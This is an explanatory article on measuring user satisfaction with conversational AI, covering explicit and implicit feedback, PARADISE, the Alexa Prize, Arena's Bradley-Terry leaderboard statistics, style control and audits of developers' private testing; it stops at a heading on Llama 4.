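# Measuring user satisfaction with conversational AI beyond pairwise preference leaderboards

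## What user satisfaction means and how it can be observed

User satisfaction with conversational AI is a user's own judgement that an answer, a conversation or a whole product met their needs or expectations. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini monitor it for signs of problems with a new release, and buyers want to know about it before they choose a model. The most visible evidence comes from public leaderboards. On Arena, a site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes. The visitor can choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, then converts these pairwise votes into a single score for each chatbot.

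A vote for one answer over another is a relative judgment, so it doesn't show whether the user found the better answer good enough. On Arena, only the "both are bad" button comes close to recording that absolute judgment. Neither kind of judgment establishes whether the user completed the task or whether the advice later proved sound.

### One conversation, five outcomes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where on her tax form to enter the rent from a spare room. The chatbot gives a warm, clear answer but directs her to the wrong box. She clicks thumbs-up, files the form and returns the next week with an unrelated question. She finds the error a month later, when the tax office writes to her.

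An observer might want to know which answer she would prefer. Had she seen a second reply that was curt and correct, she might still have voted for the friendly one, since she did not know the rule. Satisfaction is a separate measure, and her thumbs-up accurately recorded that she was content that day. Task success depends on who judges it. She would have told a survey that she had completed her form, while the tax office would have disagreed. Retention is the share of users who come back within a stated period. A seven-day count includes her as a returning customer, but a count taken after the letter arrived might not. An observer might also want to know whether the conversation left her better off, but the evidence is in a penalty notice that the chatbot's operator will probably never see.

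The example is extreme, but usability researchers found only weak correlations between such outcomes long before chatbots became common. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) cites a meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law in which effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction correlated at only about 0.2 on average. At that level, one measure accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in another, so satisfaction scores are weak evidence of success.

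### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is what an analyst infers from things users write or do, such as correcting the chatbot, thanking it, asking again or downloading the file it made. In the tax conversation, both kinds would look favourable because the user had no reason yet to complain.

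Feedback also differs in what it covers. A thumbs-up button rates a single answer, while a rating at the end covers the whole conversation. The wording of that final rating matters because a person can like the final text and resent the six attempts it took to get it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) allows for this by asking participants separately, after each task, about the output, the conversation and their own productivity. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked people to rate their overall satisfaction with each chat assistant they used, from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied). Such a rating can reflect price, speed, interface and content rules, none of which a voter judges when comparing two anonymous answers. The 388 responses came mostly from technology forums and professional networks, so they describe keen users. The tax error could show up only in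 observation over months, through repeated surveys or records of who returns.

Explicit feedback is clearer than implicit feedback, but users rarely give it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 0.6% of turns. *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sampled sessions. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated prompts, 4,773 rephrased prompts, and 756 cases in which the user moved on too fast to have read the answer properly. Written complaints and dismissals together numbered fewer than 400.

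The signals behind these larger numbers are harder to interpret. The rule for detecting repeated or rephrased prompts flags any prompt worded much like the one before it. This catches frustrated users trying again, but it could also catch satisfied users who paste the same instruction above each new paragraph they want translated. Clicks can also mislead, since *UXBench* notes that people share answers they like as well as answers they want to complain about.

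No one has found a single behaviour that can replace users' own ratings. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) compared 39 conversation features with users' ratings of about 5,000 conversations with assistants that guide people through manual tasks, and found no strong correlations. Ratings tended to be lower when more turns were spent on greetings (correlation of −0.16) and when users were wordier (−0.14). Three annotators also scored transcripts from the user's point of view, and their scores showed a gap between experiencing a conversation and judging it afterwards. The same gap affects any rating made on the user's behalf, whether by a person or an automated system.

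### Validity and reliability

Two standards apply to all of these measures. The first is validity, which means that a measure tracks what the people using it claim it tracks. Validity depends on the purpose. The thumbs-up on the tax answer is a reasonable measure of how the user felt that afternoon but a poor measure of whether the form was right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes several tests of validity that Jacobs and Wallach proposed, including whether a measure covers all relevant aspects of a concept, agrees with other measures of it, and predicts outcomes that ought to follow from it. Satisfaction research often runs into trouble at an earlier step, because studies use the word "satisfaction" for different things. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025), a review of how researchers measure the experience of using ChatGPT, lists under satisfaction items such as overall contentment,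 likelihood of recommending the product, and the time and number of attempts a task took.

The other standard is reliability, or whether a measure gives the same result again. One test puts the same question to the same people on two occasions. Another checks whether people answer several questions about one topic consistently. Awan and colleagues used the second test. They asked users how well each assistant performed at six kinds of work and computed Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the answers rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.80 for ChatGPT and 0.85 for DeepSeek. The second test cannot be applied to their overall satisfaction score because that score rests on a single question.

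Poor reliability also shrinks the observed correlation between two measures, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains. In the classical formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Hornbæk and Law's figure may therefore be low partly because of measurement error. But even if both measures had a reliability as low as 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.4, which is still far too low for one measure to replace the other.

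### Satisfaction and expectation

A valid and reliable rating can change even when the chatbot does not, because users' expectations change. This explanation draws on expectation-confirmation theory, which comes from marketing research. Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) treats satisfaction as a function of what people expected and of "disconfirmation", the gap between that expectation and what they got. Oliver tested the model on people who had and had not received a flu inoculation. Applied to chatbots, the model implies that a user who expects an answer worth 5 out of 10 and receives a 7 is pleasantly surprised. If the same user has used something better six months later and now expects an 8, an identical 7 disappoints. Chen and colleagues report that voters on Arena did become harsher towards models that had not changed.

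Taken literally, the theory implies that someone who expects a useless answer and gets one should be satisfied, which is unlikely. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* describes this objection as part of a major debate in marketing. Some researchers responded by replacing predictions with other standards, such as what the person desired or what earlier products had delivered. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* reports a laboratory study in which perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, in addition to its effect through expectations. A fall in ratings can therefore reflect a worse product, a higher standard or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

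According to Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, people who find a complex technology hard to evaluate may rely more on their initial expectations than on its performance. If the tax user cannot check the box number but assumes the chatbot is competent, she may base her rating on that assumption.

The theory also connects satisfaction with continued use. In a survey of online banking customers, Bhattacherjee's *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* found that satisfaction and perceived usefulness together determined whether people intended to keep using the service. The customers reported only what they planned to do, which is weaker evidence than a log of what they did.

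### PARADISE

Engineers who built telephone systems in the 1990s already had to weigh accuracy against speed. Some systems confirmed every detail and made fewer mistakes than quicker ones, but they tried callers' patience. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed in *PARADISE* that user satisfaction should determine how much each outcome counts.

Their method begins with a list of the facts that caller and system must exchange. For a train enquiry these are the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. After each call the evaluator compares the facts exchanged with the correct ones and computes kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky guesses:

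$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) the rate that chance alone would produce. In the paper's worked example, one system agrees with the key 79.5% of the time against a chance rate of 7.9%, which gives a kappa of 0.777. The evaluator also counts costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. Performance is then a weighted sum:

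$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

Each c is a cost, and N puts all the quantities on a common scale. The weights come from a regression, which finds the combination of success and costs that best fits the satisfaction scores in a user survey. With these weights, an evaluator can predict satisfaction without surveying more users.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data. In their example, the system with the lower task success earned the higher performance score because its callers had far fewer misunderstandings to repair. Task success, measured by kappa, and repairs together explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction, but that figure is not evidence because the data were invented. The paper also warns against applying a formula from one system or task to another.

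In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan had 20 novice users make four train enquiries each and then answer eight survey questions, whose scores were added to give a satisfaction score from 8 to 40. Speech recognition had the largest weight in predicting satisfaction (0.45), followed by task success (0.33), which the experimenters checked against the one correct train. Elapsed time had a much smaller weight (−0.14). Together, the three explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction. Success and satisfaction were both higher among callers who could change how the system conducted the dialogue. They found the right train in 80% of calls, compared with 55% for the others, and their average satisfaction was 31.6, compared with 26.7.

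The warning about carrying formulas over proved sound. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič ran two experiments with a weather service in which a hidden human did the listening, so that speech recognition could not dominate the results. The human also steered the dialogue in the first experiment, and a program steered it in the second. The two resulting formulas for satisfaction had no predictor in common. They explained 58% and 26% of the variation in satisfaction, but only 44% and 18% before the researchers removed outliers. Hajdinjak and Mihelič also repeat an earlier criticism of the survey, that adding up its eight answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. Questions about the clarity of a synthetic voice and about future use may well not.

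The list of predictors was also incomplete. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied the approach to conversations between library patrons and human librarians, and found that task success and dialogue costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. One measure that improved the predictions somewhat was how often the two people talked over each other while discussing something other than books, which the researchers took as a sign of rapport. The friendly tone of the wrong tax answer is another sign of rapport.

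### The Alexa Prize

PARADISE needs a task with a correct outcome, and many conversations don't have one. Amazon faced this problem in the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams that it launched in 2016. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes the goal as a "socialbot" that could chat engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5. When someone with an Alexa device said "let's chat", Alexa connected them to one of the competing socialbots without telling them which. Afterwards, Alexa asked how they felt about chatting with the same socialbot again, and they could reply with a score from 1 to 5.

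That question measures something between satisfaction and the wish to return. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) used the answers to approximate customer satisfaction, and noted that only some users gave the optional rating.

*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) analysed the hundreds of thousands of ratings from the first year. The average was 3.0 and the standard deviation 1.5, slightly more spread than if users had picked their stars at random. Users agreed little with one another, since one might reward humour where another wanted knowledge. People who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice gave lower scores, 2.8 on average, so those who come back are not always the most pleased. Recruits whom Amazon asked to judge how engaging the conversation was gave 2.4.

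Conversation features correlated much more strongly with socialbots' average ratings than with ratings of individual conversations. Socialbots with longer typical conversations had higher mean ratings (a correlation of 0.81), and those that made more incoherent replies had lower ones (−0.88). But when the researchers trained a model to predict the rating of a single conversation from its features, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the real ratings.

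By the 2018 competition, the average rating had risen to 3.61, but the median conversation lasted 2 minutes and 18 seconds, far short of 20 minutes. Customers' ratings determined the finalists that year. For the final, Amazon had three judges give the star ratings instead of the person talking to the socialbot. The judges listened to the conversation and decided by majority when it should end.

Venkatesh and colleagues also ran five smaller studies in which each participant rated three socialbots from 1 to 5. Participants often gave several socialbots the same score even though they had a clear order of preference among them.

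## How votes between two answers become a ranking

The participants who gave several socialbots the same star rating could still rank them, and Arena relies on that ability. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that holding a large crowd to one grading standard is difficult, so they ask each visitor only which of two answers is better.

Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Arena's *$100M in eight months*, a post from June 2026, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, partly because visitors can also chat with a single model. In October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to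 *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena makes money by selling evaluations, and Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. Arena's *FAQ* lists AI labs among the customers, and the public leaderboard ranks those labs' models.

### From a prompt to a counted vote

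Suppose the woman with the spare room asks her tax question on Arena, in her own words because the site sets no questions. The answer on the left is warm but wrong, and the one on the right is curt but correct. She can keep chatting with both models until she prefers one, but few people do, since conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data Chiang and colleagues published.

As soon as a user votes, the site reveals the models' names. If they vote again with the names visible, that vote doesn't count. Arena then draws a new pair of models, even if they stay in the same chat. Publicly available models typically have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Every pair includes at least one public model, but the other may be an unreleased one that a developer is testing under a code name. A public model needs at least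 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the leaderboard.

Her vote must also pass several filters, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes. One removes conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, for instance by asking its name. Such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025. Another caps the number of votes kept for each of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

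Since September 2025 a third filter has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal, who may be careless or trying to manipulate the ranking. Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested a detector that compared each person's votes with others' votes on the same pairs of models. The test covered 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. A strict setting caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight.

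No filter checks whether the voter chose the more accurate answer. To see how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge 160 past comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with one student 73% of the time and with the other 78%, while the two students agreed with each other 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, as someone who voted for the friendly tax answer would have done.

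### The Bradley-Terry formula

Arena gives every model a score, R, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give the formula on the 400-point scale familiar from chess ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and each model has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points makes the odds 10 to 1. For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is 0.64. The higher-scoring model should therefore win about 64% of decisive votes, those that pick one answer over the other.

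| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model that leads another by 20 points still loses 47 of every 100 decisive votes between them, so differences that look large on a leaderboard can be hard to notice in use.

The number 400 is a convention. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with e in place of 10 and without the 400, so one unit on their scale equals about 174 points on this one. The level of the scores is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*). A score of 1,100 therefore has meaning only in relation to other scores, and it does not measure how satisfied anyone was.

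The formula makes the stronger assumption that leads add up. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A must lead C by 200. The early Arena data allow a good test because three pairs of models had more than 2,000 votes each. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its comparisons with an older version of GPT-4, which is equivalent to a lead of 131 points. The older GPT-4 won 59% against Claude 2.1, a lead of 63 points. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should lead Claude 2.1 by 194 points and win 75% of their comparisons, close to the 76% it actually won.

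Preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that the Bradley-Terry model can produce biased rankings when this happens. The same early data contain a slight example, though the margins are so small that they are probably chance. Claude 2.1 won 52% against Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral won 51% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo won 51% against Claude 2.1. But if each model beat the next one in the circle 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model would still give all three the same score and wrongly predict 50% for every pair.

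### Fitting the scores

Arena can't observe the scores directly, so it estimates them from the votes by maximum likelihood, which means it finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A won 64 of 100 decisive votes against model B. A 100-point lead for A fits that result best. The result is about 53 times as probable under that lead as it would be if the models were equally good. It is also about 36 times as probable as under a 200-point lead, because a model that far ahead should have won more often.

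With more than two models, no set of scores may fit every result exactly. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, B wins 64 of 100 against C, and A wins 70 of 100 against C. The first two results imply that A should win 76 against C, not 70. The maximum likelihood scores have gaps of about 83 points between neighbours, which predict 62 wins in each of the first two match-ups and 72 in the third. Arena fits the scores for all of its models at once, so the tax user's vote slightly changes the estimates for the two models she compared and, through them, for models she never saw.

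Popular pairings could dominate such a fit, since new models have few votes and retired models can't collect more. Arena therefore gives each vote less weight the more often that kind of match-up occurs. According to the July 2025 entry in Arena's changelog, this weighting makes the scores less certain.

Arena originally used Elo ratings, the system from chess. Elo processes votes one at a time, moving points from the loser to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected win. The ratings therefore depend partly on the order of the votes, with later votes counting more. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but a fixed version of a chatbot doesn't change, so there is little reason to give its latest votes extra influence. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that scores updated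 vote by vote never settle on the true values, whereas scores fitted to all the votes together do, provided that true values exist. When Tang and colleagues used several rating systems to predict the next vote in three Arena datasets, Elo's accuracy was typically 3.6 percentage points below that of the others.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula allows only a winner and a loser, but 30–40% of the votes in those three datasets were ties. Chiang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for each model, so the percentages in the table above include half the ties as well as the wins. For example, if A leads B by 100 points and 30 of every 100 votes are ties, A's wins plus half the ties must come to 64. A therefore wins 49 votes and B wins 21, which gives A 70% of the decisive votes, compared with 64% if there were no ties. The method also can't record that both answers were bad.

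Statisticians have proposed models that treat a tie as a separate outcome. In Rao and Kupper's model, the judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two competitors falls below a threshold. Davidson's model uses a different formula but also makes ties more likely the closer two scores are. Ameli and colleagues tried both on Arena's votes and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. They got a far better fit by letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of AI models.

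Tang and colleagues suggest that the older models fit badly because ties may depend more on the prompt than on the two chatbots. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' scores hardly mattered, since ties were only 4% to 11% less likely even in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps.

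If a tie often means that the question was easy, it's a mistake to treat it as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues tested this by ignoring ties when they updated the scores but still trying to predict them. This improved the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy by about 1% on average in relative terms, and by about 2% on votes about search, where it rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The gain is small, and it comes from a version that updates scores vote by vote, so it's unclear how much Arena's published ranking would change. Still, it suggests that two models can look closer in quality than they are because many people ask questions that are easy for both.

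### Confidence intervals and shared ranks

Another batch of votes from the same people would give slightly different scores, so Arena reports a 95% confidence interval around each score. It used to calculate the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded votes, refitting the scores to each sample and measuring how much the scores vary. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly identical intervals with much less computation.

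Arena ranks models by comparing these intervals rather than just sorting the scores. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that the bottom of their interval is above the top of its own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of the ranking code, includes scores fitted to votes that the site published in July 2025. The last column below applies the rule to the top seven models.

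| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1078 | 1071–1085 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 1075 | 1065–1085 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1074 | 1067–1082 | 3 |

First place is clear, but five models share second. DeepSeek R1 ranks third, even though it scores less than one point below the model above it, because the top of its interval is just below the bottom of the March preview's. A small shift in an interval can therefore change a model's rank when nothing important about the model has changed.

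Overlaps are common near the top because the leading models are often close in strength, and close models take many votes to separate. If two models are truly 20 points apart, a head-to-head contest needs about 1,160 decisive votes before a typical result would rule out equal strength. A gap of 10 points needs about 4,600, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the votes required. Models further down can be hard to separate too. In a fit to 213,576 votes, Chiang and colleagues could only place Claude 2.1 between 6th and 18th.

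Two models that share a rank aren't necessarily equal, because the overlap rule is stricter than a direct test of the gap between their scores. The March preview and ChatGPT-4o have overlapping intervals even though they are 20 points apart. If the errors in their scores are independent, a direct test of that gap would just reach the usual 95% standard. But a leaderboard compares many models at once, which makes it more likely that a false difference will appear by chance. Chiang and colleagues note that a full guarantee for the ranks needs wider intervals to account for this.

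More votes shrink the intervals, but they can't correct a mistake that voters keep making. In the comparisons that the graduate students judged again, the original voters had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, while the two students preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. On Arena's scale, the voters' preference corresponds to a lead of about 250 points and the students' to leads of about 370 and 330. More votes from similar people would have made the 250-point estimate more precise. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and however many of them vote, the intervals don't account for how other people would have voted.

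### Style control

Voters see the length and layout of an answer before they read it. If they tend to favour long answers full of headings and bullet points, a model can gain votes through presentation alone. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control, a version of the ranking designed to separate this effect from the rest of a model's score (LMSYS, 2024).

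The method adds terms to the regression that produces the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe four, which measure differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. With length as the only added term, the formula becomes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B + \gamma z)/400}}, \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

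L is the length of an answer in tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. Dividing by the combined length makes z a proportional difference. A gap of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long. The regression uses the votes to estimate both the models' scores and the coefficient γ, which is the number of points that a difference in length is worth.

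Suppose model A usually writes 600 tokens where model B writes 300, and A wins 60% of their votes. Without style control, A leads by about 70 points. If the regression estimates γ at 150, A's extra length accounts for 50 of those points, since z is one third. The remaining 20 imply that A would win about 53% of the time if the two answers were equally long. The regression can separate the effect of length from that of the model only because answer lengths vary. A sometimes writes less than B, and in many comparisons across all the models on the site, the longer answer came from the weaker model.

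When Li and colleagues applied the method, the smaller models GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the ranking. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Longer answers win more votes, but these results don't show why. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality. When a model works through a reasoning problem step by step, its answer becomes both longer and more likely to be right. If voters prefer the better reasoning, the regression may attribute some of that preference to length and underestimate the model's quality. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials to settle the question. Such a trial could randomly vary the length of an answer while keeping its content the same,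 then measure how votes change.

Even if the effect of length and layout on votes could be estimated perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether to remove it from the ranking. The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if all answers looked alike, while the unadjusted one estimates which they prefer as the models write now. Length and layout can help users, since a numbered list is part of what makes a recipe easy to follow, and someone who has never filled in a tax form may need the longer explanation. The unadjusted ranking is closer to what users experience, but the adjusted one is more useful to someone who suspects that voters mistake length for thoroughness, as people who can't easily check an answer might.

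The right adjustment may also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for models that search the web, because it had found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat.

### Comparisons inside ordinary chats

Most of the votes described so far came from people who had chosen to compare models. Arena also has a direct mode, in which a visitor picks one model and talks to it. In early 2026, the site began interrupting some of these conversations with comparisons. Arena (2026) told users that this might happen occasionally and that they would return to their direct chat after voting.

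According to its changelog, Arena began turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models in March 2026. On 12 May it began counting new votes from these comparisons towards the leaderboards, and it planned to add the earlier ones over the following month. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals and let new models' ranks settle sooner. Users can skip the comparison, but Arena discards the skips, so every vote it counts from this source picks a winner.

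The prompts differ too, since they arrive in the middle of a conversation and the two models have earlier turns to take into account. They tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding or detailed instructions. The votes are probably closer to everyday use, because these people came to get something done and had already put work into the conversation.

A model's lead depends on what people ask, so a different mix of prompts can change the ranking even if the models stay the same. Chiang and colleagues showed this by comparing GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming a game in Python, but only 53% on recommending or rating films. On Arena's scale, those results equal leads of nearly 600 points and just over 20. An overall score weights each topic by its share of the prompts, and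 the direct chats shifted those shares towards harder work.

Arena found two biases in the new votes. First, people favoured the answer on the left. If the site assigns sides at random, each model benefits equally often, and the main effect is to move win rates slightly closer to 50%. Second, a model had an advantage if it came from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns, which could favour particular companies. For example, someone who had been talking to one of Anthropic's Claude models would be more likely to vote for another Claude model.

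Arena corrected both biases on its leaderboards for text, image input, search and documents by adding a term for each to the regression, as it does for style. If being on the left were worth 20 points, for instance, the regression would attribute those points to the position and leave them out of the model's score. The changelog doesn't give the size of either effect.

The second correction involves a choice similar to the one in style control. A new model from the same developer may win because it matches the tone and format of the earlier turns, which would be an unfair advantage in a general ranking. But people in direct mode choose which model to talk to, and someone may have chosen Claude because she likes how Claude models answer. The added term removes both the unfair advantage and that preference from the scores.

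## Audits of the leaderboard and studies with recruited panels

Arena's statistical corrections use only the votes it has collected, so they can't show whether every developer had a fair chance of a high score or whether its voters resemble chatbot users. Outside researchers have audited the leaderboard for fairness, and some have recruited their own panels to see how other people would vote.

The best-known audit is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It draws on about 2 million votes and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study because the site seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. Arena, which also has a stake in the matter, answered point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (LMArena).

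### Private testing

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard under code names, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Developers saw the results privately and could release whichever version scored best without publishing the other scores.

The best of several scores tends to overstate a model's quality, even if all the models entered are identical. Suppose a developer enters the same model several times. Its true score is 1,200, but chance variation in the votes adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. A single entry scores 1,200 on average. With two entries, the better one scores 1,210 unless both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. The best score therefore averages 1,205. With five entries it averages about 1,209,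 a 9-point gain without any improvement to the model.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, on the live LMArena site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

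The two sides disagree about how much a developer can gain this way. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, and one passage of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, argues that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

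A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. If a model has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and a third of them are ties, its score has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest of 50 such scores will be about 12 points too high on average. With only 1,000 votes per model, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, this overestimate grows to about 20 points. Users would hardly notice a difference of 11 points between two models, but an extra 11 points would have moved DeepSeek R1 past three competitors in the July 2025 scores.

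Real variants differ in quality as well as luck, which explains why the two simulations are so far apart. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. If voters prefer one version, its higher score reflects a real difference. But a developer who can try 27 versions on Arena has a better chance of finding one that voters like than a developer who enters a single model.

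LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had run no private tests before their experiments, and that they learned only after contacting Arena in November 2024 that other companies were testing several variants. The same rules may have applied to everyone, but some companies used private testing much more than others.

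Votes collected after a model's release gradually reduce the part of its score that came from luck. If 3,000 test votes put a model 11 points too high and another 9,000 votes contain no such error, the combined score is only about 3 points too high. If Arena leaves out the test votes, the error disappears. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's current policy labels any model that developers tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes, but sets no specific number.

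Arena still allows developers to test several variants of a model and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time, but Arena's policy includes neither rule. The policy reserves at least 20% of comparisons for pairs of public models, so as many as 80% could involve an unreleased model.

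Fresh votes don't help if a developer publicly releases several nearly identical models, because each collects its own votes and has its own chance of a lucky score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, simulated this by treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores. Some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single copy. Such jumps are possible because the models are so close together. The top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. The simulation also ranked models by score alone, so models with overlapping intervals didn't share a rank. According to Hays and colleagues, Arena was ranking models the same way by then.

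Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance, and that no model score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer submits two copies of a model and the lower-ranked copy scores higher by chance, the rule cuts its score to match the other copy's. The developer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so submitting an extra one brings almost no benefit. A developer who ranks its models wrongly could lower a good model's score, but a modified version of the rule ignores the developer's order once the votes clearly separate the models.

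### Llama 4

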